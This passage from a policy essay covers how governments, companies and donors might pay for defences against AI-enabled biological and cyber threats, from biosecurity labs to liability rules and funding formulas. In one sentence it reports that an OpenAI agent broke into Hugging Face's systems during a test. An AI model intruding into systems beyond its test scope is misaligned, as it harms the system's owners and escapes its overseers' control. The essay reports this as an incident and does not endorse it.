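| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Other AI programmes | £206 million |

The AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) lists the other programmes, which include chip design, local partnerships and an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) also lists the £60 million. These programmes may help British companies, but they are not defences.

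The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and on developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government says the lab has up to £300 million in support, but only a third of that is public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support from its staff.

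Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that none of the companies' share is cash. The lab will probably need a lot of computing, so the credits could free up money for other things. But, like Anthropic's credits for open-source security, they can't pay wages. And if the lab needed only £20 million of credits from each company, the other £160 million would do nothing for biosecurity. The companies may also be valuing the credits at the price they charge customers, which could be well above their own costs.

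Stan adds that the government didn't say how many years its own £100 million would cover, and named no director, site or start date. Over five years, that would be £20 million a year, which could pay for valuable research but not wide coverage. Neither of the lab's first two tasks involves cleaner indoor air, and someone else will have to pay to use its detection methods nationwide.

The lab is nonetheless evidence against a simple free-riding explanation. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so most of the benefit of a better way to spot a new virus would go to other countries. Britain is paying anyway, perhaps because it hopes to keep other benefits at home. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to expand British AI companies and spread the opportunities of AI around the country, as well as to keep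 people safe. The hope of jobs and new companies gives a government a reason to fund research, but less reason to pay for filters in nursing homes.

### Federal capacity in the United States

While Britain was announcing new programmes, the United States was trying to rebuild some that it had recently cut. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the federal government's lead civilian agency for cybersecurity. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as another $707 million and 766 full-time posts. A cut of $707 million would exceed the total funding for Britain's four security programmes.

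By May the agency seemed to be changing course and planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) described it as still rebuilding in June. Its founding director, Chris Krebs, whom Trump fired in 2020, told the Daily Herald that its capacity was "gutted". The administration denied weakening the country's cyberdefences.

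New recruits may also take time to match the expertise of the staff who left. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An agency with too few experts may struggle to judge these companies' claims about their own models, or to warn utilities about a new kind of attack.

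Federal spending on disaster prevention has also been unreliable. The Federal Emergency Management Agency spent an average of about $2 billion a year on it between 2015 and 2024, according to Rumbach's *hazard mitigation is back baby*. Annual spending varied between $704 million and $3.6 billion, then fell sharply in 2025 and has since begun to recover. The Washington Post (2026) reports that the administration has released $1.1 billion so far this year after legal challenges, but that Colorado has received nothing since July 2025. A Democratic congressman from the state accused the president of playing politics with disaster money. Former officials said the administration didn't want to give more to some states, such as California, because they were spending earlier grants too slowly.

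Neither of the earlier explanations fully accounts for these cuts. The United States is large enough to gain from many defences even if it pays for them alone, and its voters say they want prevention. The Daily Herald attributes the layoffs at CISA to Trump's anger over its past warnings about foreign propaganda and to a general drive to reduce government payrolls. Weak electoral rewards may still have contributed, because a president risks little by cutting something that few voters notice. But increasing the budget wouldn't solve the problem if the administration was unwilling to spend it.

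### Programmes that governments did pay for

Governments have sometimes paid for protection on a large scale. The WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was killing around two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. International donors paid roughly a third, and the countries where smallpox was spreading paid the rest. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out, so eradication could save it more in one year than all the donors contributed to the whole campaign.

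Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because one infected country could send the disease back to the others. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Even so, the campaign nearly didn't start, as the WHO's member states approved its first budget by only two votes.

A storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953. Within about three weeks, the government appointed a commission to plan better defences, and the resulting dams and barriers took more than 40 years to complete. The Dutch avoided the usual neglect partly because they already had institutions to manage flood defence. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, collect their own taxes for dikes and drainage, so they don't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. The law also sets standards of protection for each stretch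 of dike. Dutch taxpayers receive nearly all the benefit, which makes flood defence an easier problem than preventing a pandemic.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, began in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion. It backed six candidates and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. A vaccine is a best-shot good, since one success could protect everybody, and the United States stood to gain so much that it had no reason to wait for others. However, the programme responded to a disaster already under way and relied on years of earlier research. It also illustrates the problem of political credit, because the authorisation came five weeks after the president who launched the programme lost an election.

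The main funders of all these programmes could expect benefits far greater than the cost, even without counting benefits to other countries. Officials could also measure the results, such as cases of smallpox, the height of a dike or doses of vaccine. And all the programmes protected against harm that people had already seen. The last condition is worrying for a defensive-diffusion scenario, which depends on governments buying defences before a catastrophe makes the need for them clear.

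These conditions do not guarantee success either. The campaign to eradicate polio has had an equally clear target since 1988. Governments hoped then to finish by 2000, but the disease is still spreading.

Early detection of new viruses comes closest to meeting the conditions. A large country would gain much more than it spent, officials can measure how many people a virus infects before it is detected, and Covid has shown what a new virus can do. Early detection mostly lacks a protected budget like that of the Dutch water boards. Covid may also become a less effective argument each year as memories fade.

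Governments can count software fixes and measure how long they take. The money needed for this work is small compared with Operation Warp Speed. But no single agency is responsible for code that volunteers maintain and people use worldwide, and most people have never heard of these programs.

Water systems and hospitals resemble Dutch dikes in that most of the people they protect live nearby and could pay through local taxes or bills. But no cyberattack on a water system has yet done damage close to that of the 1953 flood, and American regulators have had to withdraw one attempt to make states inspect water systems for cybersecurity weaknesses.

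Clean indoor air has the weakest case on current evidence, because engineers can't yet tell a health minister how many infections it would prevent. They can specify how much clean air a classroom should have, and the threat is familiar, since most people remember catching something in a crowded room.

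## Ways to pay for shared defences

To get a defence built, a government can buy it, order owners to install it, promise to pay whoever supplies it, or let victims sue those who neglected it. These methods put the cost on different people and remove different obstacles, so one that works for vaccines may not help a small water utility.

### Mandates and building codes

When a building code requires new equipment, the owner pays first, then passes much of the cost on to tenants, customers or, in a public school, taxpayers. A code deals with free riding directly, because no owner can leave the job to others. It also protects landlords who want to provide clean air, since they no longer have to compete with landlords who save money by doing without.

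In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba cites fire and electricity as precedents. Cities made fire less dangerous through building codes, fire-resistant materials, hydrants and professional fire departments. The National Electrical Code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories helped make electricity safe. The testers matter because a code can't usefully require safe wiring until somebody has worked out which wiring is safe. ASHRAE 241 is a candidate standard for clean air, but nobody yet knows how many infections a building that meets it would prevent.

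Codes also work slowly, because they usually apply only to new buildings and major renovations. If these make up 2 per cent of a country's indoor space each year, a new code would cover only about 10 per cent after five years. It would take 15 years to reach the 30 per cent coverage that might slow a moderately contagious virus, and only if the equipment were very effective. A rule that included existing buildings would work faster, but many more owners would fight it.

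Inspection is fairly cheap. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, inspects each one every five years, and employs inspectors who can each visit 400 a year. It needs 500 inspectors, and if each costs $100,000 a year, inspection costs $50 per building a year. The inspectors would have to measure the air on an ordinary working day, because an owner can install a noisy filter to pass the test and then turn it down.

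For a connected power grid, a mandate helps by raising the lowest contribution, which determines how secure the whole grid is. However, a utility with no money and no security staff can't comply, and a fine would leave it with even less to spend. A mandate for small operators therefore needs a grant or a shared service alongside it. It also has to withstand legal and political challenges, which forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to withdraw its instruction on water systems.

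### Subsidies and public purchase

With a subsidy, taxpayers cover the gap between what a defence costs its owner and what the owner gains from it. The main waste comes from paying people who would have bought it anyway. If a government pays 3,000 to each of 1,000 building owners, and 600 of them had already planned to buy, it spends 3 million to equip 400 extra buildings, or 7,500 for each. That is good value if each extra building brings society a net benefit of 40,000, as in the earlier example of air-cleaning equipment, but not if the net benefit is 5,000.

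Early detection has almost no private buyers to subsidise, so the government has to buy the service itself. The Belfer Center doubts that American agencies should also build it, because they buy technology slowly and struggle to hire the necessary engineers. It proposes that the government set targets for coverage and speed and have private companies compete to meet them. Contractors already do most of the technical work for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites.

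Under the Belfer Center's plan, contracts would last five to ten years, long enough for a company to recover the cost of a laboratory. They would require every site to use sequencing that can find unknown pathogens, and would guarantee the government access to the data. Without that access, a company that lost its contract could keep years of measurements that its successor would need to recognise anything unusual in the same sewers.

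The plan's trust fund is meant to protect this spending from annual budget fights, and the Belfer Center cites the Highway Trust Fund as a precedent. But fuel taxes stopped covering that fund's spending years ago, and Congress has repeatedly topped it up. The plan's fund would also need a reliable source of revenue.

Money can't remove every obstacle to monitoring either. Some people fear that governments will use sewage samples to track individuals or stigmatise a neighbourhood, and a town whose residents distrust the programme may refuse to take part. The Belfer Center would therefore make funding conditional on removing human genetic sequences from the data and bar the police and immigration authorities from using the results unless a law explicitly allowed it.

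### Promising to buy a product before it exists

A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries has to build a factory before it knows what price it will get. Suppose each dose costs $2 to make, and building the factory adds $1 per dose. Once the factory exists, buyers can offer $2.10, and the company will accept because that is still more than the $2 it spends to make the dose. It then loses $0.90 on every dose once the factory is counted. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it builds a smaller factory or none at all.

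Under an advance market commitment, donors make a binding promise in advance to add money to the price of a product that meets a set standard. In return, the supplier agrees to keep the price low afterwards. If no product meets the standard, the donors pay nothing.

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the first large test, which they helped to design. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The two largest donors promised about three-quarters of the total, according to Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The programme offered ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a given share of the estimated annual need of 200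 million doses secured the same share of the fund.

In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. According to BioPharm International, they received this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of their doses. They therefore earned $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later.

Linking money to capacity is an important part of the design. If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, only more slowly. Children would have waited longer for doses, and the company would have lost little from the delay.

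By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine, and annual deliveries were enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues report that by 2020 it had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the advance commitment, since versions of the vaccine were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. They make a rough comparison with a rotavirus vaccine that Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two vaccines differed in other ways, including how many doses a child needed.

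Critics complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. The price was probably higher than at least one of the two companies needed, because both stayed when it fell to $2.90. But underpaying is riskier than overpaying when the product saves lives cheaply. Under one set of assumptions, Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

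A similar promise could help with air cleaning. A fund might offer $200 towards each of the first million lamps that pass an independent test of safety and performance, if the maker caps the price. This would cost at most $200 million and give manufacturers a reason to expand before they had customers. The fund should pay only after installation, however, because otherwise it might pay for lamps that are never used. The test would also need to measure the right thing, and Kremer and colleagues warn that companies lobby to have such specifications fit their own products.

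An advance commitment encourages suppliers to develop a product, but many shared defences are held back by something other than supply. For example, a small utility may not install a free software patch that already exists, and a promise to the software company would not change that. The method is also slow. Donors chose a pneumococcal vaccine that was close to completion, yet eleven years after the pledge it had reached just under half of the children in the eligible countries.

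### Europe's new rules for software makers

The European Union is trying both mandates and liability for software. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes security requirements on companies that sell software and connected devices, and a revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from them. Manufacturers pay for both and pass the cost on to customers through higher prices.

The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. National response teams receive the reports through a single platform and share them across the countries where the product is sold. These duties address one simple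 spillover, since a company that discovers an attack might prefer to keep quiet even though its warning could protect everyone who uses the same code.

Most of the other duties, including minimum security standards, apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them later. Manufacturers have to report attacks on old products but don't have to keep repairing them once the support period ends. The main rules may therefore never apply to a pump controller that a utility bought in 2026 and runs until 2046.

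Under the European Union's revised directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product, and a weakness in its security can count as a defect. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove negligence. A recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, adds that a manufacturer may be liable if its failure to provide security updates causes damage. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, so once the Act's standards apply, breaking them should make a claim easier to win.

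The directive exempts volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. A phone maker that relies on a free encryption library therefore has a new reason to pay for its upkeep, though it might still hope that other phone makers will pay instead.

National governments have been slow to adopt the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

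### What liability and insurance can't cover

The directive would help little with many attacks on infrastructure. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to property they don't use purely for work, and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses. In the earlier example of a water utility, an attack cost residents $2 million in closed businesses, bottled water and illness. Someone who fell ill because of a defective controller might win compensation, but a restaurant that lost a week's trade would have no claim under the directive. A manufacturer that had released a fix in time would probably not be liable if the utility never installed it. Most claims also expire ten years after a product reaches the market, when a controller may be only halfway through its working life.

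Courts are even less useful against an epidemic, because hardly anybody can prove where they caught a virus, so a landlord whose building has terrible ventilation has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

Liability also deters less when the possible harm is much larger than the defendant's assets. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It would refuse to spend $2 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Buterin acknowledges that many people who misuse AI couldn't pay for a catastrophe they caused, and accepts that the companies that develop or supply the models may have to share the liability.

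Compulsory insurance can partly fill the gap. A hospital, for example, would pay a premium every year, and a good insurer would do some of an inspector's work by demanding offline backups or two-factor authentication before agreeing to cover it. But insurers depend on losses that don't all happen together. If each of 1,000 clients has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, the average annual bill is $10 million, and when the losses are independent it will rarely exceed $20 million. If a single flaw could hit all the clients at once, the average might be the same, but the bill in a bad year would be $1 billion.

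Insurers tend to exclude the worst cases. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, which are among those that most worry the people who protect power and water systems.

AI developers could also pool the cost of accidents, as American nuclear operators do. Each nuclear operator buys private insurance and must contribute if an accident at any operator's plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. This gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. But the law caps what the industry pays, so the public is exposed to losses above the cap.

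### A levy on AI developers

If AI makes attacks cheaper, it seems fair to ask AI companies to help pay for the defences. A levy on their revenue would fall on shareholders and customers. It would also provide annual funding, which monitoring networks and software maintainers usually lack.

A levy of 1 per cent would raise $1 billion if the companies subject to it earned $100 billion a year. That would cover IFP's $100 million detection programme, the $300 million in cybersecurity grants that American states and towns want, and the checking and repair of all the possible open-source flaws Anthropic had found by November, roughly estimated at $76 million. About half would be left over, but even the full $1 billion would pay for only a small part of cleaning a whole country's air.

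The difficulty is deciding what to tax. A levy on revenue would miss a developer that gives away an open-weight model, even though attackers can remove the model's safeguards. A levy on the computing power used in training would include that developer, but would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training the same abilities took less computing power. A developer abroad might pay neither levy. Either levy would also make AI slightly more expensive for the hospitals and utilities that use it to defend themselves.

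A flat 1 per cent charge raises money but gives a company no reason to make its models harder to misuse, because the company pays the same either way. A lower rate for companies with better safeguards would create that incentive, but the tax authority would then need someone able to judge the safeguards.

Politicians can also let a levy lapse. From 1980 the United States taxed oil and chemical companies to help pay for Superfund, a programme that cleans up abandoned toxic sites. The taxes expired in 1995, and ordinary taxpayers took over much of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. Clean-up continued in the meantime, but the programme finished fewer sites each year.

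### Philanthropy

Donors can act faster than legislatures and can pay for things that voters have not asked for. They are well suited to funding trials, test methods and early versions of a monitoring network, because failure carries less political risk when the government has not paid for the work.

The largest potential donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In March it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, across all of its programmes (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press). Zaremba, who leads its AI resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the first two concern the defences discussed here. If they received half of the $130 million, that would be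 $65 million, less than IFP would spend on detection alone in a year.

The Foundation's long-term pledge of $25 billion is much larger, but Zaremba's essay says that it will pay for life sciences and curing disease as well as resilience, and gives no schedule beyond "the years ahead". If resilience got half of the money over ten years, and biology and cybersecurity got half of that, they would together receive about $625 million a year, enough to transform early detection and software repair. If the same money were spread over 30 years, they would receive about $210 million a year, and much of it would arrive too late for the current adaptation buffer.

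The priorities are promising, since Zaremba wants to fund defences that work against any pathogen, including air cleaning, and to protect organisations that can't afford advanced security. But the Foundation also controls a company that benefits if people believe society can cope with widely available AI. It would be unwise to let one institution decide both how strong the defences should be and when they are good enough.

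OpenAI the company made a separate $1 billion commitment in September, two months after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes it as a mix of subsidised access to the company's security tools, training, technical support and partnerships. The company will start with American operators of essential services and plans to expand abroad later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The training and technical support may be worth more to a small utility than the subsidised tools. A clerk who also runs the billing system needs someone to help install a fix, and a scanner that finds 50 more flaws could add to the clerk's workload.

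Donations can also displace public money. Suppose a state would have spent $5 million a year on sequencing sewage, and a foundation offers $4 million a year for three years. If the state then cuts its own budget by $3 million, the network gains only $1 million a year. When the grant ends, the state may have found other uses for its savings, leaving the network with $2 million a year instead of the $5 million it would have had without the foundation.

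Philanthropists who support CASPER probably haven't replaced much public spending on untargeted sequencing in the United States, because federal money for monitoring went mostly to targeted tests. Donors would be more likely to displace public money if they rescued the national wastewater system while Congress was deciding whether to fund it. They could reduce that risk by requiring the government to maintain its own spending, or by paying a share that shrinks on an agreed schedule. The pneumococcal programme required countries to pay part of the vaccine's price, although Kremer and colleagues think lower contributions might have persuaded some countries to join sooner.

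### Pledges that depend on other people

An assurance contract is a promise to pay only if enough others promise too. Crowdfunding websites use these contracts when they collect money for a project only after pledges reach the target. Assurance contracts cost the public nothing, and they help people who want to contribute but fear being the only ones.

In the earlier example, each of 100 owners can spend 10 on a defence that gives every owner a benefit of 0.5, so nobody installs it alone. A contract that takes effect only if all 100 sign gives each owner a reason to join, because an owner who signs gains 40 if everybody else does, while an owner who refuses ends the deal and gets nothing. But one stubborn or inattentive owner can also end the deal. If each owner has a 99 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all 100 sign is only about 37 per cent.

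Lowering the threshold to 80 makes the contract more robust but brings back free riding. Each of the 80 who sign gains 30, while each of the 20 who stay out gains 40, so everybody would like to be among the 20. The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser pay signers a small bonus if the contract fails. People who expect failure then have a reason to sign, which makes failure less likely, though the organiser has to risk some money.

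Many treaties work in a similar way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force only after at least 55 countries had joined, including enough rich countries to account for at least 55 per cent of rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions. It reached the threshold without the United States, which benefited from other countries' cuts without having to make its own. An agreement to fund pathogen detection could have the same weakness unless it required every large economy to join, but then any one of them could block it.

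### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding, which Buterin helped to develop, adds money from a central pool to small donations. It gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. If *n* people give amounts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If 100 people give 1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project gets 100², or 10,000, of which the pool adds 9,900. If one person gives 100, the square root is 10, and the project gets 10², or 100, so the pool adds nothing.

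The formula is designed to satisfy Samuelson's rule that everyone's marginal benefits should add up to the marginal cost. If *S* is the sum of the square roots and person *i* gives a little more, the project's funding rises by about *S*/√*c*ᵢ times that amount. In the first case, each extra penny brings the project about a pound. A self-interested person keeps giving until their own benefit from another unit of funding has fallen to √*c*ᵢ/*S*. Adding these benefits over all the donors gives *S*/*S*, or 1, which is the cost of one unit of funding. In theory, this eliminates free riding, because the pool rewards each donor for the benefit to everyone else.

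The result depends on somebody filling the pool. If the pool held only 990, the project with 100 donors would get 1,090 instead of 10,000, and each donor would have much less reason to give. The formula therefore helps allocate the money, but taxpayers or philanthropists still have to provide most of it.

Quadratic funding also assumes that donors act independently. One person with 100 to spend could open 100 accounts, give 1 from each to their own project and receive 10,000. Identity checks can prevent this, but they can't stop real people from colluding. Ten friends who each give 10 to a sham project would receive 1,000 between them, a profit of 90 each. Since all projects draw on the same pool, this would leave less for honest ones.

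In Buterin's experience, quadratic funding also tends to become a popularity contest, in which projects spend their time campaigning and the obscure code that other programs depend on gets nothing. Giving the decision to a small group of experts reduces this problem but favours projects whose members are friends with the experts. His latest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects, and the method favours the models that best match the jurors. This could suit open-source software, where the links between programs are fairly easy to trace, but it would be less useful for decisions such as which hospital needs a new firewall.

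### Which method suits which defence

| Defence | Main source of money | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | National taxpayers, through long public contracts | Privacy rules, and compensation for countries that report outbreaks |
| Clean indoor air | Donors and governments for trials, then owners through building codes | Inspectors, and subsidies for schools and care homes |
| Software repair | Companies that sell the code, plus public funds for maintainers | Paid time for people who know each project |
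| Hardened infrastructure | Customers and local taxpayers, through minimum standards | Shared specialists, and grants for the poorest operators |

Early detection is the simplest shared defence to fund because one large government can buy the whole service. Thousands of owners don't have to change their behaviour, so a mandate, a lawsuit or a complicated voting formula would add little.

A building code for clean air written before good trials might force owners to buy equipment that barely reduces infections, and the backlash could make a better code harder to pass. An advance purchase commitment could lower prices while the trials were under way, so that governments could later require equipment that owners can afford.

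Several sources can fund software repair at once. Liability gives European manufacturers a reason to maintain the free code in their products, and grants can support important projects that no manufacturer feels responsible for.

Small utilities need the most hands-on help. A regulator could require them to separate their office and control networks within two years and pay for a travelling team to do the work. The same team could report which utilities had finished. This would combine a mandate, a subsidy and an inspection, and it might cost less than sending each utility a grant and checking how it spent the money.

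## What happens if the defences come late

A late defence can still prevent a lot of harm. The amount of harm done before people get it depends on how long they wait, how often attacks happen, and whether attackers can tell who is unprotected.

### The exposed period

The exposed period runs from when a dangerous capability becomes widely available to when the defence against it reaches adequate coverage. If coverage comes first, there is no exposed period.

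Suppose that, counting from when the capability first appears in a leading AI model, anyone can get a comparable model in month 8, organisations have installed the necessary patches by month 20, and enough buildings have air cleaning by month 72. The exposed period is then 12 months for software and 64 months for airborne disease.

Four extra months before wide access would shorten the software gap by a third, but the disease gap by only about 6 per cent. Lengthening the adaptation buffer therefore helps most with defences that are nearly ready.

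Month 8 is later than most recent estimates suggest. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with private data. The shortest estimate is 64 days, which Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

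| Estimate of the lag | Wide access | Software gap | Disease gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | month 2 | 18 months | 70 months |
| Epoch AI, general average | month 4 | 16 months | 68 months |
| Barry, hacking | month 6–7 | 13–14 months | 65–66 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | month 8–10 | 10–12 months | 62–64 months |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones also changes between releases. By 3 December, the best open-weight model matched what closed models could do 93 days earlier. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If that continues, the lag will shrink, leaving less time to prepare defences.

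The dates for the defences are probably optimistic. Open-source maintainers could take years to clear their backlog of reported flaws, and finishing air cleaning by month 72 would require a building code that covered existing buildings too.

Software has already been through one period when defences came late. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches Mythos Preview's hacking ability. By about early September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, but maintainers had fixed roughly 16 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

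The length of the exposed period also depends heavily on how much coverage counts as adequate. If air cleaning spread steadily from month 0 and reached 90 per cent of settings in month 72, it would reach 30 per cent in month 24. With very effective equipment, 30 per cent might be enough to slow a moderately contagious virus and allow time for a vaccine. The exposed period for that more modest goal would be 16 months, a quarter of the original figure.

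### What a year of exposure costs

If attacks hit targets at random, the expected loss in a year is

*L* = *a* × *D* × (1 − *c* × *e*),

where *a* is the number of attacks a year, *D* is the damage an attack does to an unprotected target, *c* is coverage and *e* is effectiveness, the share of the damage that the defence prevents where somebody has installed it.

Suppose there are four attacks a year and each would do $50 million of damage to an unprotected organisation. With no defence, the expected annual loss is $200 million. A defence that is 80 per cent effective and covers half of the organisations reduces this to $120 million. At 90 per cent coverage, the loss falls to $56 million, so each year at half coverage costs an extra $64 million.

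The share of damage a defence prevents is its coverage multiplied by its effectiveness, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. If the defence prevented only 9 per cent of the damage where it was used, about the same as the reduction in infections in the English and Australian care-home trials, even complete coverage would leave a loss of $182 million.

The formula works reasonably well for burglaries or ordinary ransomware. It is less accurate for epidemics, where each infection leads to others. A little more coverage may achieve almost nothing, or it may push the reproduction number below 1 and stop the outbreak.

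An average is also a poor guide to an event that might happen once or never. Nobody knows how often people would make catastrophic attempts. If there is one every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one is about 2 per cent during a 12-month gap and 10 per cent during a 64-month gap. If there is one every ten years on average, the chances are about 10 per cent and 41 per cent.

### When attackers choose their targets

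The formula assumes that protected and unprotected targets are equally likely to be attacked, but criminals who scan the internet for old software are looking for unprotected ones. If they can always find an unprotected organisation where they can do $50 million of damage, four attacks a year will cost $200 million, whether coverage is zero or 90 per cent. If half the attacks are aimed this way and half are random, the loss at 90 per cent coverage is $128 million, more than twice what the formula predicts.

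Governments can do better by protecting the most valuable targets first. A defence that is 80 per cent effective reduces the expected damage at a $50 million target to $10 million. Once every organisation that could lose more than $10 million has the defence, an attacker gains nothing by switching from that target to an unprotected one. Governments don't have to protect every small organisation, but they do have to know which ones could cause large losses if attacked, such as a water utility or a hospital supplier.

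Hiding protection is another way to make attacks closer to random. Concealed car trackers, for example, benefited owners who didn't have one. Protection is hard to hide in software, because an intruder can often test whether a machine has a fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an AI model can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

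Somebody planning a biological attack can choose a city where the defence has poor coverage, a pathogen against which it is not very effective, or both.

Attackers who know that a defence is coming have a reason to strike before it is in place. A good defence may deter others from trying at all, which lowers *a*. But Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it is difficult to threaten a suicidal terrorist with retaliation. They conclude that a society with widely available AI has to be able to block such attacks, because it can't rely on deterring them.

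### What might follow a delay

Some people can pay to end their own exposure early. The companies on Intercept's customer board could clean the air in their offices years before most schools do, and Anthropic's Glasswing partners had months to search their own software before a comparable open model appeared.

Private protection works better against hackers than against epidemics. If equipment that cuts transmission by 75 per cent covers a fifth of settings, a virus's reproduction number falls only from 3 to 2.55. In a simple model where people mix at random, the virus would eventually infect about 90 per cent of people instead of 94 per cent. The owners of offices with the equipment would be safer at work but would still live in a country with an epidemic. Their early purchases might also give influential people less reason to ask for public spending.

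A first disaster could speed up work on defences. The Dutch built their great sea defences after the flood of 1953, and technology companies found money for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Suppose a deadly outbreak in month 20 persuades a government to equip buildings with air cleaning in 30 months. Coverage would arrive in month 50, which would cut the exposed period from 64 months to 42, but people would already have died in the outbreak. A cyberattack in month 20 might not speed up air cleaning at all.

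The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that even a disaster would be enough to make governments act. He argues that Covid did not lead them to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences against the next threat. He understates the emergency response to Covid, but the cuts that followed support his doubts about lasting preparation.

A government that has run out of time to build defences might restrict AI instead. Kapoor and Narayanan expect policymakers to be forced into this if they don't invest in resilience. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight releases and access to powerful closed models, probably through licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary because they respond to harms that have not happened, burden companies that are not attacking anyone, and often bypass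 the legislature. They ask supporters of such measures how far they would go, and whether, for example, they would let a researcher who builds advanced models move abroad.

Restrictions don't always last. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read everyone's private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But dynamite bombings helped cause a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

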